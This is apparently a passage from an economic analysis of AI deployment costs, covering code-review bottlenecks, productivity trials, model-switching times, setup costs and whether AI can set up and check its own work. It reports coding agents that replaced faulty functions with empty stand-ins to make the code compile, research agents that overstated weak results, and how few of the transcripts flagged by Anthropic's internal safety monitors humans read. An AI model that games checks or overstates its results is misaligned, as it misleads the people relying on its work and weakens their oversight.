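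Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a great deal. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before they used agents. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those without AI.

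*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. People with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five attracted more comments. Comments are a doubtful measure of human attention, though, because review bots wrote about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied.

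Together, these studies support the claim that people check a smaller share of AI-written code, at least where output has grown quickly, but they provide much weaker evidence that quality has already declined.

### From written code to released software

If review and other human work hold back production, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

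Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But with all three kinds of tool, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and releases rose by 30%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

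From this pattern, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. In GATE's formula for combining tasks, this corresponds to a ρ of −3, which allows much less substitution than the default of −0.65. With two equally important stages that start out balanced, unlimited output from the first would raise total output by only 26%. Software development has more than two stages, so this is only a rough guide to the bottleneck's strength.

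Checking is probably not the only cause. Teams may put more changes into each release instead of publishing more often, so 30% more releases could mean well over 30% more software. On the other hand, total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown, even though the number of new apps has grown in most of the four app marketplaces in the study. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, such as an insurer's claims system.

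### Measuring the human time

METR's randomised trials measure how long people spend on the work, which counts of commits and releases don't show. The time recorded with AI includes instructing it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Supervision and correction apparently took them more time than the AI saved.

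*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

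METR considers the second trial unreliable and its estimates probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Other developers would not take part. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A better model can therefore cut the human time needed for a given result by almost half. However, this task was easy to supervise, because timing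 the script is enough to check whether it runs faster.

AI research may be moving faster than these trials suggest. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined benchmark score, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR's 11-week investigation, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises, did not find evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. This counts against the idea that human checking already limits AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

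Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the measured pace of progress only doubled. Time spent waiting for reviews or for experiments to run could explain some of the difference. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity, as METR has previously found developers doing when they report their own speed.

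## Moving an AI worker from one task to another

Suppose the insurer's AI workers now handle spoiled-food claims reliably, and the insurer finds more valuable work for them. GATE treats the move as instant and free, which is nearly true for the chips alone.

### How a chip changes jobs

If both tasks use the same model, nothing on the chip has to change. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a developer's standard model with their own prompts. Chips running such a model can process a food claim and a tax return side by side, with only the input text differing.

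A task that needs a different model takes longer to start. The server has to copy the new model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, from storage into the chips' memory. It also has to start the serving software, compile the model's code and calculate how much memory is left for requests. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this process, called a cold start, takes between about 50 seconds and five minutes, depending on the size of the model.

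Copying a model's weights to a new server can take less time than the rest of the start-up work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, started six fairly small models on a server that had never run them. One with 7 billion weights took 74 seconds, including 7 for copying and 24 for compiling. Much of the remaining work gives the same result on every server, so they had the first server store its results in shared memory for the others to read. Start-up times fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21. The test used two servers and only emulated the shared memory, so the gain in a real cluster may differ. Copying takes a larger share of the time for larger models. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, loading a model with 30 billion weights took 58 of the 107 seconds needed to start it. Start-up time also depends on the software, and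 *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that it varies more than fourfold between versions of one serving program.

Switching models is much faster if the new model's weights are already in the server's ordinary memory. *ServerlessLLM* (2024), an early system, loaded models 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than earlier software. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cut the overhead of switching, which could otherwise take tens of seconds, by 97%. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the AI chip read weights from ordinary memory without copying them first. In the C2CServe paper's own comparison, a switch took 1.7 seconds with ServerlessLLM, 119 milliseconds with Aegaeon and 50 milliseconds with C2CServe. C2CServe's speed depends on an unusually fast link between the processor and the AI chip.

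Fine-tuned models often don't need a full swap either. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that a server can then store one shared model and a small adapter for each task. According to *Predictive-LoRA* (2025), adapters for a model with 7 billion weights range from about 13 to over 100 megabytes, while the model itself takes about 14,000 megabytes. *S-LoRA* (2023) served thousands of adapters from one machine.

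| Change on the server | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same model | None | |
| Large adapter, from ordinary memory | 28–45 milliseconds | *Predictive-LoRA* |
| Whole model, from ordinary memory | 50 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds | Luo and colleagues |
| Model with under 10 billion weights, from storage | 50 seconds | Yuan and colleagues |
| Model with about 70 billion weights, from storage | 160 seconds | Yuan and colleagues |
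| Model with over 400 billion weights, from storage | 300 seconds | Yuan and colleagues |

Real services can be slower than laboratory tests. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) covers 27,415 adapter loads in an image-generation service. Each load took 4.4 seconds on average, but generating an image there took over 23 seconds even without an adapter.

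Switching can also waste work that the chip has already done. As a model reads a document, the server caches intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the text for every new word. With ordinary adapters, changing the adapter halfway through a case makes that cache useless. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested adapters that don't change how the earlier text is processed, so the server could keep the cache. Some steps then ran up to 58 times faster. This helps when several specialised adapters work on the same long file, but a chip that finishes its food claims before starting on tax returns loses very little cached work when it switches.

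The chip also needs enough new work. It processes requests in batches so that it can read the weights once for the whole batch. A batch can mix requests for different adapters but not for different models, and *LoRazor* (2026) shows that a batch of 256 requests gets slower as the number of adapters in it rises. Xiang and colleagues found that 17.7% of the chips in Alibaba's cloud service served only 1.35% of the requests. Those chips averaged fewer than 0.2 requests a second, but could have served several a second with a single busy model. Moving a chip to a rare task can therefore waste most of its capacity, even if the switch is fast.

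The switch itself costs very little. If eight chips rent for $3 an hour each (an invented price), a five-minute reload costs $2. One reload a day uses about 0.35% of the chips' time and one an hour uses about 8%, so an owner would notice the loss only with very frequent switching.

### Memory, contracts and data rules

Chips also differ in how large a model they can run. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Yuan and colleagues ran one on two Nvidia H20 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or on eight L40 chips, which have 48 gigabytes each. A model with more than 400 billion weights needs over 400 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so it doesn't fit on eight L40s, which have 384 gigabytes in total. The owner could spread the model over several servers, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower connections.

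GATE's R_i, the compute needed to match one person, is the same for every chip. In practice it also depends on the chip's memory and connections. When AI learns a harder task that needs a larger model, the best older chips can move to it, but the others may have to stay on easier tasks.

A contract can tie a company to compute for much longer than it takes to reload a model. Microsoft sells reserved capacity on its cloud platform in units that work with any AI model it supports there. An insurer with such units can move them from one model to another without a new contract. But it pays for every hour, even when no requests arrive, and gets a discount only if it commits for a month or a year. The discount covers one type of deployment, often in one region, and the insurer may have to pay a fee if it cancels early.

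An insurer that gives up capacity may not be able to get it back, because other customers can take it, so it has a reason to keep paying through a quiet spring in case storm claims arrive in summer. GATE's planner would use those idle chips elsewhere. But the insurer's committed payments are a sunk cost, so it can try a new task on the idle capacity without paying more for compute.

A law, a contract or the insurer's own policy may also require customer data to stay in a particular region. The extra cost is usually small. Anthropic charges 10% more than its standard price to keep processing in the United States (*Data residency*), and the French developer Mistral charges the same premium for processing in the EU or the US (*Regional inference*).

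The choice of regions can be a bigger problem than the price. Anthropic's own service lets customers choose only between processing in the US and processing anywhere in the world, so an Australian insurer that has to keep its data at home would need another provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can restrict processing to Australia, according to its *Regional availability by models*. But the insurer then can't use spare chips in Virginia when the Australian ones are full. Firms can also block their own requests by accident. AWS warns that if a customer's security settings allow only one of the three US regions used for a model, requests sent to the other two will fail.

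### What the insurer has to rebuild

When the insurer moves an AI worker to another task, it keeps the model's general skill, the scaffolding and the shared connections, but has to replace the rules, tests and permissions. It also needs reviewers who know the new field. Someone who checks food claims can probably learn to check travel-delay claims, but checking tax returns takes a tax accountant, and without one, adding AI workers would only produce more unchecked returns.

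The insurer also has no record of how accurate the AI is at the new task. After a year of food claims, it may know that the AI gets 95% right and check only a sample. When the AI moves to a new task, the insurer has to check more of its work at first and pay for another $6,000 sample of reviews.

At the access costs assumed earlier, a move that needed one new system would cost $80,000. A move to an unfamiliar field would cost more, say $150,000 in total, including new rules and tests.

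### When a move pays

If g is the extra money that the AI workers would earn each week on the new task, n the number of weeks the gain will last, and K the switching cost, the move pays when

g × n > K

The gain from moving an AI worker is the difference between what the new and old tasks are worth after paying for compute, review and errors. If the old task is worth $20,000 a week and the new one $25,000, the gain is $5,000 a week. At that rate, a switching cost of $150,000 takes 30 weeks to recover, and one of $80,000 takes 16.

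The insurer starts to gain from the move only once the new task is running. If the opportunity lasts 40 weeks from today but setup takes 14, the insurer gains $130,000 over the remaining 26 weeks and doesn't recover the $150,000. However, the AI workers can continue the old task while staff prepare the new one.

Switching pays off faster when more AI workers move, because the gain grows with their number while most of the switching cost stays the same. If ten times as many moved, they would earn $50,000 a week more and recover the cost in three weeks, as long as there was enough work for them. Some moves are therefore worthwhile for a large insurer but not for a small one.

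If the insurer has already set up both tasks, only the reload matters. Suppose the chips earn $10,000 a week on the old task and the reload takes five minutes. The insurer loses about $5 of output. If the new task earns $5,000 a week more, the insurer recovers this loss in ten minutes. Treating reallocation as free is therefore a good approximation for tasks that are already set up.

### The range of inaction

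When moving has a cost, a firm should ignore differences between tasks that are too small to repay it. Economists call these differences the range of inaction. If switching costs the insurer $150,000 and it expects the gain to last 50 weeks, it should switch only if the new task earns at least $3,000 a week more. GATE's planner would move the AI workers for a gain of $1. With switching costs, two insurers with the same tasks and prices may use their AI workers differently because they started with different tasks.

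A factory that converts its machines to a new product usually has to pay again to convert them back. The insurer doesn't, because the rules and tests for food claims still exist. If travel claims are disappointing, the AI workers can return to food claims within minutes, but the insurer can't recover the $150,000. The range of inaction is therefore wide for a first move to a new task and very narrow for a move back.

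It widens again if the insurer neglects the old task. If the insurer skips the yearly retest ($30,000 in the earlier example) and other updates for two years, it may have to redo much of the setup before its AI workers can return to that task.

Uncertainty makes the range wider. Suppose the gain will end after either 10 or 50 weeks, with equal probability, and the insurer will find out which after 10 weeks. The average is 30 weeks, so at $5,000 a week an immediate move breaks even. If the insurer waits 10 weeks, it can avoid moving if the gain has ended. If the gain continues, the remaining 40 weeks bring in $200,000, or $50,000 after the switching cost. The chance of this is 50%, so waiting is worth $25,000 on average. In this example, moving at once is better than waiting only if the gain is above $7,500 a week.

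The simple rule therefore gives a minimum. During a takeoff, a better model might make both tasks obsolete within months, so firms would have good reason to require much more than that before moving an AI worker.

### Why firms may keep spare tasks ready

Some firms may prefer to set up tasks before they need them. Suppose travel-delay claims surge for eight weeks once a year, and AI workers earn an insurer an extra $20,000 a week during the surge, or $160,000 in total. Allianz needed almost 100 days to set up Project Nemo, so an insurer that took as long and started when the surge began would miss it completely. If it instead pays the $150,000 for setup in advance and $30,000 a year for upkeep, it earns $130,000 a year after upkeep and recovers the setup cost with the second surge. But it also needs reviewers it can call on at short notice, and they are harder to keep in reserve than software.

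A model kept for a particular task doesn't need to occupy any chips while it is idle. In the Alibaba data that Luo and colleagues analysed, the median model in use was idle for 96% of hours. Some may be forgotten experiments, but others presumably belong to customers who need them only occasionally. Giving each model its own chips would be very wasteful.

Sharing chips works better if they can switch quickly. Xiang and colleagues calculate that if M models each get λ requests a second, and a request takes T seconds, the average number of models at work at any moment is

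M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If 100 models each receive a request about every 27 seconds (3.7 requests per second in total) and each request takes 17 seconds, an average of about 47 models are in use at once. A service that switches models only between requests therefore needs about 47 chips. Aegaeon can pause one model in the middle of a request and run another, so up to seven models can share a chip. On Alibaba's service, it cut the chips needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213.

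Adapters allow similar savings. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that moves adapters between servers as demand changes. On one company's workload, the system needed half as many chips as S-LoRA. Faster switching therefore makes it cheaper to keep a task ready, but doesn't reduce the $150,000.

### How a person changes jobs

Suppose that moving to a different kind of claim costs an insurer $10,000 to train one adjuster, or $150,000 to set up the AI. For a single post, the person is much cheaper to move. But the insurer has to train each adjuster separately, so 1,000 posts would cost $10 million. It can copy the AI setup to every identical post at almost no extra cost, so the total stays at about $150,000. With these invented figures, the AI is cheaper to move once there are more than 15 posts.

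The posts have to be identical, though. If one regional office follows a different procedure, someone has to find that out and add it to the instructions.

Copying also tends to happen only within a firm. An adjuster who joins a competitor brings years of experience, but the AI's rules, labelled claims and tests stay with the first insurer. The competitor has to produce its own, even if both rent the same model. If an insurer spent $150,000 on this and had 20 posts, the cost per post would be $7,500, somewhat less than training a person. With five posts, it would be $30,000. Copying therefore mainly benefits large employers.

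### Models that don't learn on the job

People also learn at work without anyone planning it. After a few months, an adjuster knows which office emails its photographs, though nobody has written it down. A model normally starts each job afresh. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls continual learning, the ability to keep learning from one's own work, "a huge bottleneck".

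Patel disputes the view that today's models would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. He argues that large companies have not rebuilt their work around these models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers are stubborn. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his own production work.

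The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he works out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done." The insurer's setup works this way, since the instructions for one claim also serve for the next 100,000.

Repeating the instructions is cheap. If they are 10,000 tokens long and the provider charges $3 per million tokens read (an invented price), reading them costs 3 cents per claim, or $3,000 a year for 100,000 claims. Caching the processed instructions can reduce this. Noticing that an instruction is missing and writing it down is the expensive part, though an employee does both without being asked.

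Mowshowitz's reply is convincing for routine work in large volumes. A hundred hours of setup is a lot for one podcast but very little for a company that edits 10,000. Patel's argument is stronger for jobs where every case is different, or where the skill depends on taste that is hard to put into words, because the setup for those jobs may never be finished.

The simplest substitute for continual learning is to let an agent keep notes and read them before its next job. Written procedures improved agents' results in *SkillsBench*, which suggests that text can provide much of what a worker would otherwise have to learn. However, the procedures that agents wrote for themselves did more harm than good. An agent with a year of adjusters' corrections might write better ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved earlier reasoning, which shows that memory can help a great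 deal within a job, but not that an agent can build up useful experience over months.

A developer could also update the model's weights as it works. Each insurer's experience could go into a small adapter that loads in milliseconds, so hardware would not be much of an obstacle. But the model might learn too slowly. An adjuster needs to hear only once that a photograph may arrive by email, while a model might need many examples before it applied this reliably. The insurer also approved a particular version of the system, so a model that changed every night would need constant retesting.

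By December 2025, Patel expected progress on continual learning to be gradual. He wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore did not expect whichever company made progress first to gain a runaway lead.

In the same essay, reproduced in the forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. The first claim is too strong, because training that pays for itself within a year is worth buying even if it is obsolete after two. The training also lowers the switching cost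 for every customer who uses Excel, though it doesn't help a model use an insurer's own policy database.

Patel also recognizes the benefits of copying. According to the subtitle of another essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, everyone is underrating the "collective" advantages of AI. If one AI worker could learn on the job and pass what it learned to all the others at the same firm, it would combine the main advantages of people and software.

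Even then, moving an AI worker between tasks would have a cost. A worker with a year's experience of one insurer's food claims would be worth more to that insurer than a new copy, but most of that experience would be useless for tax returns. Continual learning could therefore widen the range of inaction even while making setup cheaper.

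## Whether AI can do its own setup and checking

People do most of the setup and checking at the insurer. If AI becomes good enough to replace an adjuster, it may also be good enough to replace the engineer who connects it and the colleague who reviews its decisions. The insurer would then pay for compute instead of wages for that work.

### The remote-employee argument

A company that hires a remote insurance adjuster creates an account, sends the claims manual, and expects the new employee to learn the rest from old files and colleagues, all without rebuilding its software. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in 2024 for an AI that a company could take on in the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares Claude to an employee who is given increasingly open-ended tasks, though Anthropic still sees large gaps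 in Claude's ability to choose goals.

The most ambitious use of AI that does its own setup and checking is in AI research. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, published by Inference Magazine, describes a common view in which a developer builds an AI as good as its top researchers, runs millions of copies, and uses their discoveries to train a better AI. The developer could not run millions of copies if people had to set up and check each one.

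At the insurer, a remote employee of this kind would replace a good deal of human work:

| What the AI does | Human work it replaces | What the insurer still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the manual and old files, and asks about gaps | Writing rules and procedures | Tokens, and staff time to answer |
| Uses the same screens as staff, or writes its own connectors | Engineers' work on connections and scaffolding | Tokens, and an account in each system |
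| Builds tests from old claims | Labelling claims and writing test software | Tokens, and a ruling where old decisions conflict |
| Reviews the decisions of other AIs | Most human review | A second model's tokens, and the errors both models miss |

In the earlier example, fitting the model to spoiled-food claims cost $150,000: $90,000 for engineers' time and $60,000 for adjusters' time. Suppose AI does all the engineers' work for $10,000 of compute. Setup then costs $70,000, and the break-even volume falls from 10,000 claims to about 4,700. If the adjusters also need only ten days to answer questions, setup costs $15,000. The insurer then breaks even at 1,000 claims, so small insurers would gain the most.

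The argument assumes that AI can use ordinary software as well as a person can. A researcher at Epoch AI tested this on tasks from their own job. They asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, to copy an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. It moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task, including posting the article on Epoch AI's website, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Those estimates predate today's models and may be too low.

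### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best example of AI doing its own engineering and checking is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to do it. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and many of its bugs were memory errors that Rust's compiler would catch.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

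The compute cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year, or about $750,000 at the $1,000 a day assumed earlier. Compute replaced most of that labour. Sumner's own 11 days would add $11,000 to the compute bill, so compute made up about 94% of the total.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that AI agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, but none of it worked at that point. The agents then took longer to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and get Bun's tests to pass.

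Those tests made the project possible. The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. A full run on Linux included 60,624 tests and almost 1.4 million checks. Each failure gave an agent a specific fault to fix, and the failure count measured progress. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

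The tests for this project were free, but writing them from scratch would have cost about $1.9 million if each one took a developer 15 minutes. That is more than ten times the compute bill. AI could have written many of them by running the old program and recording the results, because the old program defines what the new one should do. An insurer has only its old claims to test AI against, and two adjusters may have decided the same kind of claim differently.

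The agents also needed more supervision than the headline suggests. Some ran commands that interfered with each other's work. When told to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to add a rule against it. Before accepting the result, he checked that the tests were really running. Nineteen known faults still got through, and his team has since fixed them all. In one, a line that updated Bun's development server was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked in testing but not after release.

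Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used. His claim that the new version works has some outside support, since Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, so few other engineers could have judged the translation as well as he could.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI. As Epoch AI explains, the tasks in O*NET are too broad to track the automation of AI research. Its own list contains more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, according to a glossary entry by Envisioning. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5, with the lower levels covering more limited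 help:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI alone |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026). At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use, all without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

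The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. A task counts only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so small improvements in many tasks could produce a big rise. The index also doesn't measure how long people spend supervising each task, which could be ten minutes or half a day.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's criticisms included the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over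 25% of its research and development* (2026).

Other figures from Anthropic suggest that each piece of work needs less supervision. Between August and December 2025, its staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But total review work can still grow if output rises faster than the review needed for each piece falls. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.6, and review takes up more than three quarters of it.

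Software already does nearly all of Anthropic's safety monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before it is carried out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, so people read roughly one in every one to two million. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they would not stop a badly designed experiment. The figures also don't show how much dangerous behaviour the monitors missed.

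### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that had no ready-made tests. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

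The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial data sets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both papers also broke the conference's length limit. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, produced nearly all the same failures.

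Both agents left over half their model budget unspent and stopped with hours to spare, so more money would not have helped. A lack of criticism was not the main problem either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own review process never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the study. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

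In these two cases, AI was better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them. In Bun, an agent could see from a failing test which result was wrong, whereas acting on the criticism "your data set is too small" meant abandoning days of work. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and newer models have since been released. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. Still, their study is better evidence about open-ended work than the Bun project, where the goal was fixed from the start.

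### Tests, proofs and a second model

Running a test takes almost no compute, but tests cover only the cases that someone included, whereas a formal proof covers every case. Someone writes down exactly what the software must do, an AI or a person writes a mathematical proof that it does so, and a simple program checks each step. An insurer could use this method to prove that its software never pays more than the policy limit. But a proof can't establish that the limit is right, or that a photograph shows spoiled meat.

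A second model can judge almost anything, but it can be wrong. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising the checking, using seven coding models. The models worked on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the table, a cost of 1 is the cost of the same model with no added checking.

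| Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, after an instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 points | −1.1 to 3.9 points | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| The same agent, after the software rejects its finished work | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| A separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

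The critic was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with no memory of the work and could run its own tests. In one task, an agent had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. The new program passed all the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the old one didn't.

These are averages over seven models, and some models did worse with certain kinds of checking. Kimi-K2.7-Code was less accurate on Terminal-Bench with most of the self-checking designs. In one task, it tested its work by adding content to a website and failed because it didn't remove that content afterwards.

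Adding critics raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench with diminishing returns, from 62.7% with one critic to 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. Four critics cost a third more than one, including the time the agent spent on corrections. The best of these setups, four rounds of review, reached 66.1%, so about a third of the attempts still failed.

Suppose a critic brought the insurer a similar gain, raising accuracy on the complicated claims in the earlier example from 70% to 79% and compute from 50 to 62.5 cents per claim. The total cost of a claim, including human review, would fall from $35 to about $29.30. The critic would make human reviewers more productive, but at this level of accuracy the insurer would still need them. Without human review, the cost would rise to about $42.60 per claim, because about one claim in five would still be wrong.

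### Shared blind spots

Adding reviewers works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors, independently of the others. Two reviewers then miss 4%, and four miss 0.2%. But some errors may be invisible to all of them. If s is the share of errors in this blind spot, m the share of other errors that one reviewer misses, and k the number of reviewers, the share that gets through is

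s + (1 − s) × m^k

| Reviewers | Errors missed with no shared blind spot | Errors missed if the blind spot covers 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10.1% |

Adding reviewers cannot bring the last column below 10%. Two copies of the same model are likely to share more blind spots than two models from different developers, but different models can also make the same mistake if they use the same information. If the insurer's manual has an outdated limit for spoiled meat, every model that reads it will approve the same wrong payment. A reviewer that looks up the current policy would catch the error, even if it is a copy of the model that made it.

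Sumner applied this principle by giving his reviewing agents only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and telling them to assume the code was wrong. One of them found that code which had compiled without errors would release the same memory twice.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it isn't always a problem for a coding model and its critic to come from the same developer. Their critic was a Qwen model, and on Terminal-Bench the two Qwen coding models gained more from it on average than the other five did. On SWE-bench, Kimi and MiniMax gained the most. The critic could run the code, so it could detect a wrong result even if it would have made the same mistake. A second model's approval is much weaker evidence when that model only reads the work and can't check it independently, as when it judges whether a claim looks honest.

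### What might still need people

Legal responsibility can't pass to the AI. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer has to be able to sue someone, and an AI has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. But companies already take responsibility for their software's decisions without having a person approve each one. The insurer could do the same for all its AI's decisions and set money aside for errors. Human review would then be unavoidable only where a law or regulator requires a person to make the decision.

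Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle, because adjusters may be slow to explain their work to the system that will replace them. Defenders of the remote-employee argument can reply that new employees face the same difficulty and still learn the job. An AI could ask questions and share the answers with every copy of itself. If the records are confidential, the insurer could run the model on its own computers. Collecting the knowledge would then take less work, but someone would still have to answer the questions at least once per firm.

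Even a perfectly informed AI would need to know what the insurer wants. After a big storm, managers might choose to pay doubtful claims quickly to protect the company's reputation, or to check them more strictly. An AI could lay out the options and perhaps predict what the managers would say. One decision could cover thousands of claims, so its cost per claim would be tiny. This argument is weaker for research, where choosing what to do next is a large part of the work and the part the agents did badly in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

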